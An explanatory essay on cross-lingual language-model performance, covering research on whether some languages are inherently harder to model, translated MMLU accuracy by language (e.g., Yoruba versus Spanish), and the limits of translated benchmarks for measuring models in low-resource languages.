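Perhaps some languages would be harder for a neural network even with a good tokeniser and plenty of text. Ryan Cotterell and colleagues asked this in 2018, using the proceedings of the European Parliament in 21 languages. Perplexities per token aren't comparable across languages, so they divided the total loss on a translation by the length of the English version:

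$$\text{bits per English character}=\frac{-\log_2 p(\text{translation})}{\text{characters in the English version}}$$

Cotterell and colleagues trained a separate model for each language and compared them by dividing each model's loss on a sentence by the number of characters in the English version. "I drink water" has 13 characters, counting the spaces, so a Finnish model with a loss of 26 bits on "Juon vettä" would score 2.0 bits per English character, however many letters or tokens the Finnish sentence contains. They found higher losses in languages where words take many forms. This pattern disappeared when they reduced every word to its dictionary form, so they attributed it to word endings.

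A year later, Sabrina Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues extended the test to 69 languages, mostly with translations of the Bible. They treated the loss $y_{ij}$ on sentence $i$ in language $j$ as the product of the sentence's content and the language's difficulty, apart from random variation:

$$y_{ij}\approx n_i\,e^{d_j}$$

A language with a difficulty $d_j$ of 0.1 needs about 10.5% more bits than one with a difficulty of 0 to express the same content. This time the connection between word endings and difficulty did not hold. Simpler properties, such as the number of different words in the text, predicted difficulty better. That number depends partly on word endings, so the two papers disagree less than it seems.

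In 2025, Catherine Arnett and Benjamin Bergen found that models predicted text less well in languages like Turkish, which string many endings together, than in languages like English. Of the explanations they tested, the amount of training text accounted for the gap best, when they measured that amount by content instead of bytes. A gigabyte of Khmer, for example, holds only about as much content as 250 MB of English. When the datasets matched in content, most of the difference between the types of language disappeared. Whether the tokeniser split words at the boundaries between their meaningful parts didn't explain the gap.

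Arnett and Bergen concluded that the way a language builds words doesn't make it harder for a model to learn. This counts against the worry that a model would need much more text to learn Finnish as well as English. It doesn't rule out other kinds of difficulty, and the practical problem remains that some languages have far less text than others.

English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026. Languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. The World Bank links this to weaker AI models. Arnett and Bergen's result makes that link plausible, but the World Bank compared speakers with web addresses and didn't measure any model's accuracy. Counting addresses also gives a one-line page the same weight as a long article.

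### Accuracy by language

OpenAI has published some of the clearest figures on accuracy, in the system cards that accompany its new models. It had professional translators put MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions in English, into 14 languages. Some of the results, in percent:

| Language | GPT-4o (2024) | o1-preview (2024) | GPT-5 with reasoning (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.7 | 90.8 | not listed |
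| Spanish | 84.9 | 88.9 | 91.0 |
| Hindi | 80.6 | 87.8 | 89.9 |
| Bengali | 80.1 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Swahili | 77.1 | 84.8 | 88.0 |
| Yoruba | 62.0 | 73.7 | 80.6 |

For languages with plenty of text, the gap with English is now small. Spanish was 3.8 points behind English with GPT-4o and 1.9 behind with o1-preview. Hindi and Bengali had nearly caught up with Spanish by GPT-5. In little over a year, Swahili's gap with Spanish fell from 7.8 points to 3.0, and Yoruba's fell from 23.0 to 10.4, which still left Yoruba well behind.

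The gap between the two languages has narrowed less when measured as a ratio of error rates. GPT-4o got 38.0% of the questions wrong in Yoruba and 15.1% in Spanish, a ratio of 2.5. For GPT-5, the figures are 19.4% and 9.0%, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio changed little because accuracy improved in both languages.

Even this comparison may make GPT-5 look more consistent across languages than it is. In 2024, Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, such as a wrong answer in the key, so nobody should expect a score near 100%. If these faulty questions lowered a model's score by 6 points in every language, its remaining errors would be 3.5 times as frequent in Yoruba as in Spanish for GPT-4o, and 4.5 times as frequent for GPT-5. The gap between the two languages would then have narrowed partly because Spanish scores had almost no room left to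 improve.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may have narrowed the gap further. Google reported an average of 91.8% on this test for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and Anthropic reported 91.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Averages are a poor way to check whether the gap has narrowed, because a low score in one language has little effect on them. GPT-5 averaged 89.4% over the 14 languages, and leaving out Yoruba would raise that only to 90.0%.

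Other tests show larger gaps for languages with little text. On AfriMMLU, the models Lundin and colleagues tested averaged 30 points lower in the 16 African languages than in English, but only about 6 points lower in French. The models, some of them small, date from 2024 and early 2025. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, scored 8 to 12 points higher in the African languages than the other models. On MMLU-ProX, which covers 29 languages, Weihao Xuan and colleagues tested 36 models in 2025 and found gaps of up to 24.3 points between languages with a lot of text and those with little.

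Larger models don't always narrow the gap between languages. In the Qwen2.5 family, going from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters widened Hindi's deficit relative to English by about 13 points, because English scores rose more. The smallest model did badly in every language, which left little room for a gap. While English scores still have room to rise, the gap can grow even as accuracy improves in both languages. It tends to shrink once English gets close to the maximum.

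### The faults of translated tests

All the accuracy figures above come from questions translated from English. Translation gives every language the same questions, so the scores can be compared. But a question written for American students may be an odd test of a model's usefulness in Nigeria.

In 2024, Shivalika Singh and colleagues checked a sample of questions for Global MMLU, a benchmark covering 42 languages, and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture. Of those that required knowledge of geography, roughly 85% were about North America or Europe. Models ranked differently on the culturally specific questions than on the rest.

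A model could do well on a test translated into Swahili by learning American history from English pages and understanding just enough Swahili to follow the questions. This transfer is useful, but a good score is little evidence that the model knows Tanzanian law or can write a natural Swahili letter. Translated tests probably overstate how well models do at such tasks.

Translation mistakes can instead lower a model's score. If a translator picks the wrong term for a concept in economics, a model that knows both the language and the subject may still choose the wrong option. These mistakes are more likely in languages with few specialised translators or no settled technical vocabulary, which also tend to have little text. Some of the gap between Spanish and Yoruba could therefore come from worse translations. To measure how much, researchers would have to give the translated questions to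 well-educated speakers of both languages and compare their scores.

Questions written in each language avoid these faults. Angelika Romanou and colleagues collected nearly 200,000 of them from local exams in 44 languages for INCLUDE, a benchmark released in 2024. Its scores measure local knowledge better, but they are a poor guide to differences between languages because one country's driving test may be easier than another's civil service exam. Researchers therefore need both kinds of test to measure local knowledge and compare languages.

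### Why the gaps can't be traced to pre-training alone

A low score in Yoruba could come from a tokeniser that splits its words into many pieces, too little Yoruba in pre-training, post-training done mainly in English, or badly translated questions. These problems usually occur together, since a language with little text online also tends to have a small share of the vocabulary, few people writing examples for post-training and few translators to check a test. Comparing more languages doesn't separate the causes if they vary together across most of those languages.

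Two of the models Lundin and colleagues tested show how much post-training can matter. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same pre-trained network as DeepSeek-V3, with the same tokeniser. For a language with 2.5 tokens per word, the fitted lines predict an average accuracy of about 58% for V3 and 69% for R1. Both models had the same pre-training, so it can't explain the 11-point difference. Someone who compared only V3's scores in English and Zulu might have blamed pre-training for errors that later training could fix.

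A model can score lower in one language than in another and still have gained more from pre-training there. Suppose a system without pre-training would score 70% in English and 40% in Yoruba, and pre-training raises these to 91% and 81%. Yoruba is still 10 points behind, but it has gained 41 points against 21 for English. To measure the real gains, researchers would have to train comparable systems without pre-training in both languages. No developer of a current model publishes such a comparison, and a large language model without pre-training could hardly answer at all.
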